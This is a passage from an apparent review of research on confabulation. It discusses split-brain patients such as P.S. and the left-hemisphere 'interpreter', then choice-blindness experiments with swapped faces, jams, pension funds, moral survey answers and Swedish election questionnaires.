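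Together these results make it more likely that P.S.'s answer came from a general tendency. But nobody in the guessing game was explaining their own behaviour, and someone who looks for patterns in lights may not invent reasons for what he does. It is also unclear whether a single process produces all these results. A false memory of a scene and a wrong guess about a light both go beyond the evidence, but many other mistakes do too, so the similarity is weak evidence for a single process.

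The division between the hemispheres is also less sharp than the name "interpreter" suggests. Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth later found frequency matching in the right hemisphere when the game used faces. Marinsek and colleagues acknowledge that the right hemisphere is good at some judgements about causes, such as whether one moving shape has knocked into another. Each hemisphere may look for patterns in the material it handles best, and the left may handle the material that people put into words.

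### How many patients, and how often

The published evidence of split-brain patients explaining their own actions and moods comes from very few people. Besides P.S. and V.P., they include the patient who stood up and the one who drew the face. Marinsek and Gazzaniga name neither, and the two could be the same person. Another patient, L.B., gave a thumbs-down to three pictures in a row that had gone to his right hemisphere. He said, "Guess I'm antisocial," when the experimenter questioned the third rating.

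The number is small partly because the tests with written commands require a patient to read with his right hemisphere, which most patients could not do. LeDoux and colleagues reported that P.S. had more language in his right hemisphere than any split-brain patient before him. At about age two, he had severe convulsions that began in the left side of his brain, and damage there at that age can lead the right hemisphere to take on some language. LeDoux and colleagues warned that although his case showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, it did not show what normally exists there.

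To work out how often patients invent a reason for an act that the right hemisphere caused, and how often they admit that they don't know, researchers would need a record of every time a patient was asked and what he said. In their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*, Gazzaniga and LeDoux say that P.S. gave answers like the one about the chicken shed in trial after trial, which is better evidence than a single anecdote but doesn't provide a rate. The later reviews by Gazzaniga and his colleagues retell the most memorable answers and give no counts.

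Some patients do admit that they don't know. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, describes patients who saw a spoon with only the right hemisphere and then found it by touch with the left hand. If the experimenter said "Correct!", a patient might ask how he could have picked the right object when he didn't know what he had seen. Marinsek and Gazzaniga quote one of the earliest patients, who found herself opening a door with her right hand while pushing it shut with her left. She said that the muscles on her left side did not coordinate very well with the rest of her body, rather than inventing a reason for wanting the door shut.

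These cases count against the claim that the interpreter produces explanations regardless of circumstances. Patients seem more likely to invent a reason when the act would make sense for someone in their position. People often stand up to get a drink, and a shovel can be linked to a chicken. A person has no obvious reason to open and shut a door at the same time, so the woman looked for a fault in her muscles. She still gave an explanation, and it was incomplete, but it correctly implied that she did not have full control of her left hand.

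### A guess or something that felt like a memory

P.S. confabulated only if he believed his explanation, and he might have known he was guessing. Gazzaniga and LeDoux thought he did believe it, because he stated it as fact and not as a suggestion. But people often state guesses as facts, particularly when the question implies that there is an answer. Gazzaniga told MPR News that he had put the question "sort of confrontationally", and P.S., a boy facing two scientists, may well have felt that he ought to have had a reason for pointing to the shovel.

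V.P. said she didn't know why she was frightened, and mentioned the room and Gazzaniga only as possible reasons. L.B. began his remark with "guess" and may have been joking. Only P.S. and the patient who stood up gave false explanations without hedging, so they are the clearest examples of confabulation. Even they may not have felt that they were remembering anything.

The experimenters could have learned more by asking P.S. whether he remembered thinking about a chicken shed before he pointed, or how much he would bet that this was the reason. If he had claimed to remember the thought, his answer would have been a false memory as well as a false explanation. If he had said that it must have been the reason because nothing else made sense, he would have knowingly made an inference. Nisbett and Wilson's theory allows for both possibilities.

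### Whether the snow scene stayed on one side

Research on other patients has made it less safe to assume, as the usual reading of the test does, that P.S. could not have used the snow scene in his answer. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers with differing views, sets out what they agreed on. Most split-brain patients cannot tell whether two pictures on opposite sides of the dot are the same, although they can when both pictures are on the same side. But wherever something appears in view, every patient tested so far can report that it has appeared and roughly where, in words or with either hand. When patients in the early studies said that they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't tell what was there.

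Researchers disagree about how this information gets across. The surgery leaves deeper connections between the hemispheres intact, and these may carry some of it. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side. A third possibility is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere sets off a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect and use.

The hemispheres can also appear to cooperate when their contributions are combined only outside the body. Gazzaniga and a colleague once flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. One hemisphere had directed the drawing of the bow, and the other had then taken over the hand and added the arrow. When they tried "sky" and "scraper", which he would have had to combine in his head, he did not draw a tall building. The hemispheres may have taken turns drawing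 the smiling face as well.

The larger disagreement is whether such a patient has one mind or two. De Haan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the evidence could not settle this. In the abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's 2026 symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, de Haan reports that two patients with complete callosotomies recognised things on either side well above chance, whichever hand they used and when they answered aloud. He thinks surgery may split perception without creating a second conscious agent. At the same symposium, Miller reported that a newer group of German patients showed no sign of unified control on a similar task. He tracked their eyes, which matters because a glance to the side would let both hemispheres see the picture.

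P.S.'s own results make it unlikely that he recognised the snow scene and merely had trouble putting it into words, as he might have if de Haan's result applied to him. On every trial in which LeDoux and colleagues sent the key words of a question to his right hemisphere, he could not say the words, even though he spelled out good answers. Even if he knew that something had flashed up on the left, he could not have inferred from this that it was snow. If he had had even a vague sense of snow, it is odd that he explained choosing the shovel by referring to chickens.

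Another difficulty is that P.S. may have had two minds. If a second mind in his right hemisphere chose the shovel, then the P.S. who answered Gazzaniga was explaining someone else's choice. He was wrong to treat the choice as his own, but he did not fail to observe his own choice process, because that process took place in the other mind. The test would then be evidence that people can mistake another agent's act for their own and explain it fluently, but weaker evidence about introspection. If P.S. had a single mind, his answer is stronger evidence against the reliability of introspection, because he saw the snow scene, acted on it, and still gave the wrong reason.

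### The 2025 callosotomy studies

Two recent studies of the German patients give evidence about how much of the corpus callosum has to be missing before information stops crossing between the hemispheres. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients who had complete callosotomies with a man they call BT. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back.

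The researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides, because the fibres at the back connect the visual areas, but to fail at everything else. Instead, he passed every test. When an experimenter touched a finger on one of his hands, he correctly indicated the matching finger on the other hand in all 10 trials. TJ, one of the complete-callosotomy patients, managed this in only 4 of 30 trials, although she made no mistakes in 26 trials when she responded with the hand that had been touched.

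Some of the other comparisons rest on very few trials. BT was scored as succeeding when he named four of five objects placed in his left hand, while a complete-callosotomy patient who named three was scored as failing. But the overall difference between BT and the others is large, and the brain scans are consistent with it. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that complete callosotomy severely disrupted the coordination of activity between the hemispheres, while partial callosotomy left it largely intact, even when only a centimetre of fibres remained. BT was scanned and tested about six years after surgery, so his brain may have had to reorganise itself first.

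Neither study tested the interpreter. The closest thing to a test is an anecdote about TJ, who was trying to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and after struggling for a while she said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter may have been at work, though they stress that this is a single observation.

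Unlike the patient in the chicken shed case, who was explaining a choice made by his right hemisphere, TJ was explaining the failure of her right hand, which her left hemisphere controls. Her explanation may also have been roughly right. After a callosotomy, patients tend to be poor at arranging shapes when they rely on the left hemisphere. If the pattern looked confusing to her, "something wrong with my vision" was a reasonable description of the problem.

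### From patients to everyone

Gazzaniga told MPR News that when he heard about the chicken shed, he realised that "we do that all day long". One reason to think people with intact brains do it too is that cutting a bundle of fibres is unlikely to give anyone a new ability to make up explanations, so P.S. could presumably do it before his surgery. Split-brain patients also hold ordinary conversations and say that they feel no different. Myers (1984) argued that their brains are likely to be representative of normal ones, since both hemispheres are intact and the surgery came well after the hemispheres had specialised. She also noted concerns about the small number of patients and the effects of long-term epilepsy. The concern about epilepsy applies particularly to P.S., because his began so early.

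But surgery may have removed a check on the interpreter. Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere tends to produce explanations while the right tends to test them and reject the bad ones. They cite an experiment with patients whose treatment temporarily suppressed one hemisphere. The researchers told the patients that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state, then asked whether Zambia has a flag. One patient said that it did while his right hemisphere was suppressed, but while his left was suppressed, he asked how he could possibly know. If an intact right hemisphere raises such doubts, ordinary people should confabulate less readily than P.S. did.

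The evidence for this proposal is mixed. Marinsek and colleagues point to two studies in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the right frontal lobe in healthy people. Those people relied more on their existing beliefs when the beliefs conflicted with logic, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. Split-brain patients also do not develop delusions, although one might expect them to if they had lost their only means of rejecting bad explanations. The left hemisphere must therefore be able to do some of the checking, even though it did not reject the chicken-shed explanation.

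A bigger obstacle is that most people would know the cause that P.S. missed. Someone with an intact corpus callosum who saw the claw and the snow scene would say that he had picked the shovel because of the snow. BT's results suggest that even a centimetre of fibres might be enough for that. Gazzaniga's claim holds only if the intact brain has other gaps between what causes a choice and what produces the spoken explanation. The experiments with word pairs and with the foreign teacher suggest that it does. P.S.'s case shows that a person can have such a gap without noticing it, but studies of split-brain patients cannot show how common these gaps are in intact brains.

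BT could help to test this. If experimenters flashed the claw and the snow scene to him and he explained the shovel by the snow, they would know that his remaining fibres had carried information about the snow between the hemispheres. They could then show him something on the left too faintly or briefly for him to report and see whether it still affected which card he chose. If it did, and he explained his choice as confidently as P.S. had, it would be much harder to blame the surgery.

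## Choice blindness for faces, jam and other goods

Researchers can detect false reasons in people with intact brains by changing the outcome of a choice instead of hiding its cause. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. On some trials, the experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it.

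### The card trick

Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter always made the swaps on trials 7, 10 and 14. On those trials, he held up two photographs, each with a card showing the other face hidden behind it. When the participant pointed to a face, he laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after last seeing the faces, and he immediately asked for the reasons for the choice. For comparison, he also asked for reasons on three trials without a swap.

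Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The researchers also used two sets of face pairs for the swaps, with average similarity ratings of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar).

Two people were excluded because they saw through the trick when the experimenter performed it badly. In the remaining 354 manipulated trials, people showed signs of noticing the swap when it happened, called concurrent detection, on 46 (13%). The researchers counted any hint that something had gone wrong. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. Unlimited time helped somewhat, but five seconds was no better than two, and the similarity of the faces made no detectable difference.

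Afterwards the experimenter interviewed everyone. He began by asking what they thought of the experiment and ended by explaining the swaps and asking whether they had noticed any. Those who said yes looked through their photographs and picked out the ones they thought he had swapped. The researchers counted every correct pick as a detection, even if the person had also picked unswapped photographs. By this count, people detected at most 26% of the swaps at any stage.

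These are percentages of trials, and the percentage of people who notice at least one swap can be much higher. In an earlier version on a computer, 22 people each faced five swaps. They detected 32% of the swaps, but 13 of the 22 people detected at least one. In another early version, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the photographs both while choosing and while explaining, yet they still missed most of the swaps. People also underestimate how easily they can be fooled. Of those in the card experiment who noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone swapped their choices like this.

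### What the reasons show

Raters scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to say that they had no idea, and their answers were no shorter. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but only in 5% of the answers.

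Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation of this result, that people may be confabulating on ordinary trials too, since they sound the same when they cannot be describing their actual choice. But the similarity is weak evidence for that. The average answer was 33 characters long on ordinary trials and 38 after a swap, about the length of "I chose her because she had dark hair". The raters had little text to judge, and a true reason that short can easily sound invented. Mistaken people are also often as confident as people who are right, so equal confidence mainly suggests that confidence is a poor guide to whether a reason is true.

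The content of the reasons is more informative, because some people mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, a man who chose a photograph of a blonde woman might then receive one of a brunette and say he chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair cannot have attracted him to a blonde woman, so his answer is false if he means it as a report of what caused his choice. It is confabulation only if he believes he chose the brunette, and we cannot tell that from his words alone.

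Other people described the face they had originally chosen. One, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, explained his choice by saying "because she smiled." Johansson and colleagues call these reports unquestionably truthful. His answer shows that he remembered something about the woman he chose, but not that her smile caused the choice. He may have remembered the smile and assumed, as most people would, that smiles are attractive. It is also odd that he mentioned a smile while holding that photograph. He may have noticed the swap and been too polite to say so, or he may have hardly looked at the card.

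Answers such as "she has a nice face" would fit either woman. The researchers also could not sort the reasons from ordinary trials in this way, because participants were holding the photo they had chosen. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many of those reasons were true.

### Jam, tea and pensions

People may be unusually bad at keeping track of photographs of strangers, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tested other kinds of choice in *Magic at the marketplace*. They set up a tasting stall in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's goods. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell, and swapped either the jams or the teas for each shopper. Their jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. After the shopper sampled a jar, an experimenter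 closed it and put it back upside down. The shopper then chose a favourite, sampled it again and explained the choice, but the second sample was the other product.

Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once and claimed afterwards to have noticed another 6% or 7%. In a further 12% or so, they remarked that the second sample was different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was the product they had turned down. Altogether they detected about a third of the swaps. They did better with the least similar pairs, but still detected fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between teas smelling of mango and of aniseed. They could apparently tell the products apart, since they rated the ease of doing so at 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea on a scale from 1 to 10.

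Hall and colleagues considered whether shoppers had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. They pointed out that shoppers had a chance to say so after hearing about the trick, and that many were surprised or even disbelieving. This is a good argument, because someone who has just learned that she was fooled has good reason to claim that she knew. They also argued that shoppers who had kept quiet about a swap should have been less confident in their choice, and they found no drop in confidence. This argument is less convincing, because a shopper who knew she had been given the wrong jam would have no reason to doubt which one she preferred.

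Hall and colleagues promised half of the shoppers a gift of whichever jam or tea they chose, expecting this to make them pay more attention. The gift made no difference to the detection rate for jam, and for tea the rate was lower with the gift (20%) than without it (46%). The researchers suspect that some of the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed the swap when they had not. They consider it less likely that people were reluctant to complain about something they were getting for free. Under either explanation, the detection rate does not accurately measure how many shoppers noticed.

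In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) studied a more consequential choice, although the money was imaginary. They asked 100 people in Ireland to build five pension portfolios, each with three to six funds picked from a brochure. People spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio. In two of the five, an experimenter replaced one fund with another before the portfolio appeared on a screen for the person to explain. People detected between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. This is a range because the experiment ended as soon as someone noticed a swap, so the researchers didn't know whether those who caught the first would have caught the second. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of detection by about four percentage points.

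Raters examined 115 explanations that people gave for swapped funds after missing the swap. They judged that 62% described the fund the person had originally chosen, and that only 20% contained details that contradicted it. One participant had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds but was shown the name of a biotechnology fund. The participant said it was attractive because it was based on European government bonds, remembering the original fund but attaching its description to the wrong name. So someone can miss a swap without having forgotten what the chosen option was like.

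Detection can also be much higher than in any of these studies. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, cite an earlier experiment with mock eyewitnesses who tried to pick a culprit from a line-up. When researchers swapped the face a witness had picked for another, witnesses missed 71% to 82% of the swaps. When a witness had picked nobody and the researchers later claimed that she had picked someone, witnesses missed only 12% to 18% of the changes. To notice the second kind of change, a witness only has to remember that she picked nobody, rather than remember a face.

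Forgetting does not fully explain choice blindness, however. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers changed three of each person's ratings by three points and asked them to explain the ratings. People detected about 40% of the changes. The researchers later told everyone that some ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. People gave the false rating only about 3% of the time and came within one point of their original rating about 85% of the time. Their memory was not significantly better for the ratings whose changes they had detected than for those whose changes they had missed. They may have been judging the faces afresh instead of remembering. Even so, most people who accepted a false rating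 could have found out that it was wrong by checking.

### Noticing without saying so

Covert detection means noticing a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for it in two computer experiments with 64 people. In the first, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair they thought had been rated higher in a photography competition. About half of them believed that correct answers would improve their chances in a prize draw. On 16 trials, they then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds, saw one photograph for five seconds, and explained why they had chosen it. On eight of those trials, it was the photograph they had rejected. An eye-tracker measured their pupil size throughout.

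After the trials, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything special, and then told them about the swaps. They asked those who had noticed a swap but not mentioned it why they hadn't. Finally, they gave everyone a sheet showing all 30 pairs and asked them to mark the ones they thought had been swapped. The second experiment followed the same plan but had no prize draw. Its 23 participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces, shown in black and white.

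With the colour photographs, people mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. On the sheet, they marked 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned and only about 3% of the pairs without a swap. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap marked nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with them and given reasons. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained why they had chosen the photograph. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had made a mistake. The prize draw had no detectable effect on how often people mentioned swaps.

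The evidence is weaker for faces. People mentioned 60% of the swaps, but on the sheet they marked only 29% of the rest. Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report, but the figure was 83% for photographs and 29% for faces. The faces are much closer to what people saw in the card experiment.

On the other hand, 29% is probably too low because the sheet was a poor test of memory for faces. People marked only 53% of the face swaps they had complained about aloud, which they must have noticed. They also marked about 9% of the pairs without a swap. If people mark 53% of the swaps they noticed and 9% of those they missed, then they had noticed a little under half of the face swaps they kept quiet about. The true share could be higher, since complaining about a swap probably makes it easier to remember. It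 could also be lower, since someone who missed a swap might still mark it if she saw the two faces together again, remembered describing one of them, and realised she would never have picked it.

Hindsight of this kind could also have inflated the result for the colour photographs, but it cannot explain all of it. Before the researchers mentioned swaps, 30 of the 41 people volunteered that some of the photographs were not the ones they had chosen, so some people had only seemed to be choice-blind.

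| Study | What people chose | Reported at once | Detected by any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces, with a card trick | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Hall and colleagues | Tea | 14% | 32% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 25% | 29–37% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs, on a screen | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces, on a screen | 60% | 72% |

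Grassi and colleagues' results differ from the others partly because their participants faced eight swaps, and people who have caught one swap look out for more. Only 10 of the 41 spoke up at the first swap of the colour photographs, which is closer to the rates in earlier studies. Grassi and colleagues also counted a clear description of the original photograph as a report of the swap, whereas Johansson and colleagues treated such a description as a truthful reason.

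### What a widening pupil can show

Pupils widen when people are surprised or aroused. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap than on ordinary trials, even when they didn't mention the swap. The researchers take this as objective evidence that people had noticed it.

The wider pupils after unreported swaps are good evidence that the wrong photograph affected people, but they could have reacted to it without being aware that it was wrong. Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening in an earlier study and thought the cause might be mental effort in people who did not know about the swap. Grassi and colleagues reply that Pärnamets and colleagues never asked people to identify the swaps afterwards, so their data probably mixed swaps that people had missed with swaps they had noticed but not reported.

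That reply does not explain one of their own results. In the face experiment, people's pupils widened even after swaps that they neither mentioned at the time nor marked on the sheet. They may have noticed these swaps, kept quiet and then forgotten which faces were involved, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they never became aware of. The colour photographs do not help to decide between these possibilities. Only 11 people, with 16 usable trials between them, contributed to the same comparison there, and the result was too uncertain to show whether their pupils had widened.

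Grassi and colleagues also found that pupils widened about as much after unreported swaps as after reported ones. Some of these comparisons involved so few people that they had less than a 60% chance of detecting a moderate difference, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the responses were the same. Using pupil size alone, the researchers correctly sorted individual trials into swapped and unswapped 66% of the time for photographs and 61% of the time for faces, when guessing would have been right slightly more than half the time. They could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones. What people said afterwards is therefore stronger evidence for covert detection than pupil size.

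Neither experiment used a physical trick, which limits what they can show about the card and jam studies. A person at a computer can easily think she pressed the wrong key. In the card experiment, a participant pointed to a face and watched a man slide what looked like the same card towards her. She would have had to accuse him of cheating to insist that it was the wrong one. Grassi and colleagues see no reason why covert detection should occur only on computers, and it may be more common when complaining amounts to an accusation. But a good trick can also persuade people that they must have misremembered, and those people are not covertly detecting the switch.

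The interviews point to a real difference between the two kinds of experiment. After learning about the swaps, everyone in Grassi and colleagues' experiments who answered the question said they had noticed some. In the card experiment, many people still said they had noticed nothing after being told, even though claiming to have noticed would have made them look more observant.

### Reluctance to contradict the experimenter

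If people keep quiet about a swap because they trust or defer to the experimenter, they should speak up more when he seems unreliable. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with faces on a screen, reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In the first, a fake Windows error interrupted the task between the first and second swaps. An actor playing a researcher came to fix it and either seemed sure of himself or admitted that he didn't really know how. Of the people who had met the unsure researcher, 44% reported the second swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

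In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant in the waiting room and either praised the laboratory or criticized it. None of the people who had heard praise reported the first swap, but 25% of those who had heard criticism did. The third experiment, run online with 442 people, used only a welcome message that made the research team sound either experienced or inexperienced. The message had a smaller effect in the same direction, again on the first swap. In all three experiments, the difference had faded by the last swap.

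In the second and third experiments, people who had been led to expect incompetence also reported more swaps that had not happened. This suggests that they had become more willing to complain, and perhaps no better at noticing swaps. But reluctance to complain probably doesn't fully explain the low rates. In the first two experiments, one of the buttons for giving a reason read "I chose the other card". Clicking it takes much less courage than accusing someone in person, yet people in the first experiment used it for only about one swap in five.

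*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) tested whether people accept swaps out of politeness. Some earlier studies had found that autistic people conform less to the opinions of others, so if politeness were the reason, they should report more swaps. The study compared 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults, although the abstract gives 16 and 21. Each participant faced five swaps of faces on a computer and could tick a box reading "I did not intend to choose this face". The two groups detected about the same number of swaps, on average no more than two.

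The article's results do not fully support its conclusion that choice blindness reflects a failure of introspection rather than social demands. Both groups caught so few swaps that a difference between them would have been hard to detect. The researchers also never measured whether their autistic participants were less susceptible to social pressure. The results do make it less likely that politeness is the main reason people accept swaps on a computer, where there is nobody to contradict.

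Two other findings suggest that people miss some swaps altogether. Sagana and colleagues had 119 people watch films of minor crimes and pick the culprits from line-ups, and later presented them with faces they had not picked. Some people first read a warning that identification procedures can produce errors. They questioned the swapped faces sooner than the others did, but had not detected more of them by the end of the study. The warning seems to have made people readier to speak up about swaps they would have reported later anyway.

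In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel told people to look out for false outcomes, but they still missed some. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues had predicted that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them. Vogel's participants had no social reason to keep quiet about a swap, because their task was to report them.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided people in describing how they had chosen. With this guidance, people detected 80% of the swaps. Marchant and colleagues report a rate of 33% without it. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of the process through particular mental acts.

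Guided people were much better at knowing which face they had chosen, but it is less clear whether they also learned how they had chosen it. A person only has to remember the face to detect a swap, and spending time describing a choice with expert help probably improves that memory even if the description is wrong. The same limitation applies to every detection rate in these studies, since a shopper who notices that she has been given the wrong jam may still be mistaken about why she preferred the other one.

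### What is left of the confabulation

A person who knows she rejected a photograph but explains its merits anyway is only offering a justification, like Swati in Bortolotti's stocking example, and is not confabulating. Grassi and colleagues estimate that up to 33 of the 41 people who saw the colour photographs did not report at least one swap they had noticed. Explanations given after a noticed swap are not evidence that people sincerely invent reasons.

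Other people may have changed their minds. Several of Grassi and colleagues' participants said that the two photographs were very similar, and one called the choice "a 50:50 decision". Someone with little preference may be content with either photograph and may honestly say what she likes about the one in front of her. She is wrong only if she gives this as the reason for her original choice.

Other people come to distrust their own memory because of the trick. Grassi and colleagues regard them as reasonable, since they are changing their beliefs in response to strong evidence. A man who has just watched the experimenter hand him the brunette's photograph may well be reasonable to conclude that he chose her. But the photograph is no evidence of why he chose her. He is confabulating if he then says, and believes, that it was for her dark hair, whereas if he says it was probably her hair, he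 is knowingly guessing.

Finally, some people never notice the swap. In Grassi and colleagues' face experiment, people neither mentioned nor later marked 26% of the swaps, though they may have noticed some of these and forgotten them. The share was probably larger in the card experiment, where so many people denied noticing anything. But people can miss a swap without confabulating, as most of the explanations in the pension study show.

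That study has the clearest count of invented reasons. Out of 174 swaps, raters found 23 explanations (about one in eight) that contradicted the person's original choice. The count is cautious because raters gave people the benefit of the doubt whenever a detail could fit either fund, so some of the vaguer explanations may also have been invented. The researchers had already excluded swaps that people said they had noticed when asked at the end, so most of the 23 were probably sincere. In one of them, a participant who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds justified the Asian fund on the screen by saying that there was a big boom going on there.

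## Choice blindness for moral, political and religious attitudes

People vote, argue and sometimes fall out over tax, immigration and religion, and they expect to know their own views on these subjects. Few care for long which of two strangers is prettier or which jam they preferred at a tasting stall. Moral, political and religious attitudes are also much closer to a person's lasting goals than these preferences are, because they concern what she thinks ought to happen.

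Attitudes are a harder test of choice blindness than faces, because someone who has forgotten what she marked on a survey can reread the question and ask herself what she thinks. If she has forgotten a stranger's face, she has nothing to compare the photograph with.

### Altering a completed questionnaire

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave a survey on a clipboard to 160 people walking through a park. Participants rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as one on whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news.

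The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over reversed versions of some of the statements on the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. When she turned back to the first page, her marks were where she had left them, but some of the statements beside them now had the opposite meaning. The experimenter asked her to read out three statements, two of them reversed, and to explain her ratings.

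For example, someone might have agreed that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden, but would now find her mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter would check that she understood the statement ("so you do agree that…?") before discussing it. Participants who missed this swap went on to defend the reversed position.

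Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals. They caught 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues immediately, and claimed afterwards to have noticed a few more. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. The reversals they missed moved their answers an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so many of them had expressed clear opinions. Those who objected usually said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

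Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing what anyone had originally marked. For 53% of the participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view. In the pension study by McLaughlin and Somerville, by contrast, most explanations still described the fund the person had actually chosen. The difference may be due to the task. People defending a pension fund had to describe it, and they remembered the original, whereas people defending surveillance needed only an argument, and most adults have heard arguments on both sides.

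That also makes it harder to say when these people were confabulating. A man who chose a blonde woman's photograph cannot have chosen it for her dark hair. But someone who marked that surveillance should be forbidden may already have thought that it could stop an attack, and given more weight to privacy. If she now offers stopping an attack as a reason for permitting surveillance, she may be sincerely reporting something that matters to her. She is mistaken about which side she took, and she is confabulating if she also believes that this reason explains her original answer.

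### The Swedish election survey

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a different trick late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign. Participants marked on a 100-millimetre line how firmly they intended to vote for the left-wing or right-wing coalition. They then rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

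Meanwhile, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers favouring the other coalition. When he took the form back, he stuck these over the originals, so this time the answers were changed rather than the statements. He did this to 113 people, while another 47 discussed their real answers. On average, he altered about seven answers per person, moving each mark 36 millimetres.

Participants explained about four of their altered answers and corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then went through the form with them and counted how many answers favoured each coalition. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted their voting intention, or their original answers if they had been undecided. All of these participants accepted the total as their own. Only one person suspected that anyone had tampered with her form.

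When participants marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the false total. In the comparison group it moved less than 2 millimetres. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the people with altered forms were willing to consider switching coalitions, while in polls about 10% of the electorate were undecided.

The 48% includes the roughly 18% of participants who were undecided before they saw any false answers. Another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 10%, or about 11 people, switched coalitions. So about 29% dropped or reversed their support, which is still a striking result for a few minutes with a doctored form. It may not hold elsewhere. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports no change in voting intentions in an experiment in Argentina.

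### Preferences after an accepted swap

If someone accepts a false answer only to get through an awkward conversation, accepting it should not affect what she says later. Researchers have tested this prediction in several experiments, first with faces.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from the same pairs again. People chose the face they had first chosen 93% of the time after an ordinary trial, 57% after a swap, and 44% after a swap they had not detected. People who missed a swap therefore chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

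They had also spent longer looking at that face, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. To test this, the researchers openly handed 20 other people the face each had rejected and had them look at it for ten seconds. They stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been through a swap in a matching version of the experiment. Believing they had chosen the face apparently had an effect beyond that of looking at it.

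Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, point out a flaw in the first of these experiments. Right after each explanation, people rated both faces, always starting with the one they supposedly preferred. Some may have given the first face the higher score and stuck to that later. The effect was smaller but still present in the second experiment, which had no ratings, so the order of the ratings may account for part of the original result.

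Taya and colleagues moved all the ratings to the end of their experiment with 32 people in Singapore. About six minutes after choosing, people still preferred the face they had chosen, but a swap had weakened that preference. Explaining an unswapped choice had strengthened it. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, both effects had disappeared.

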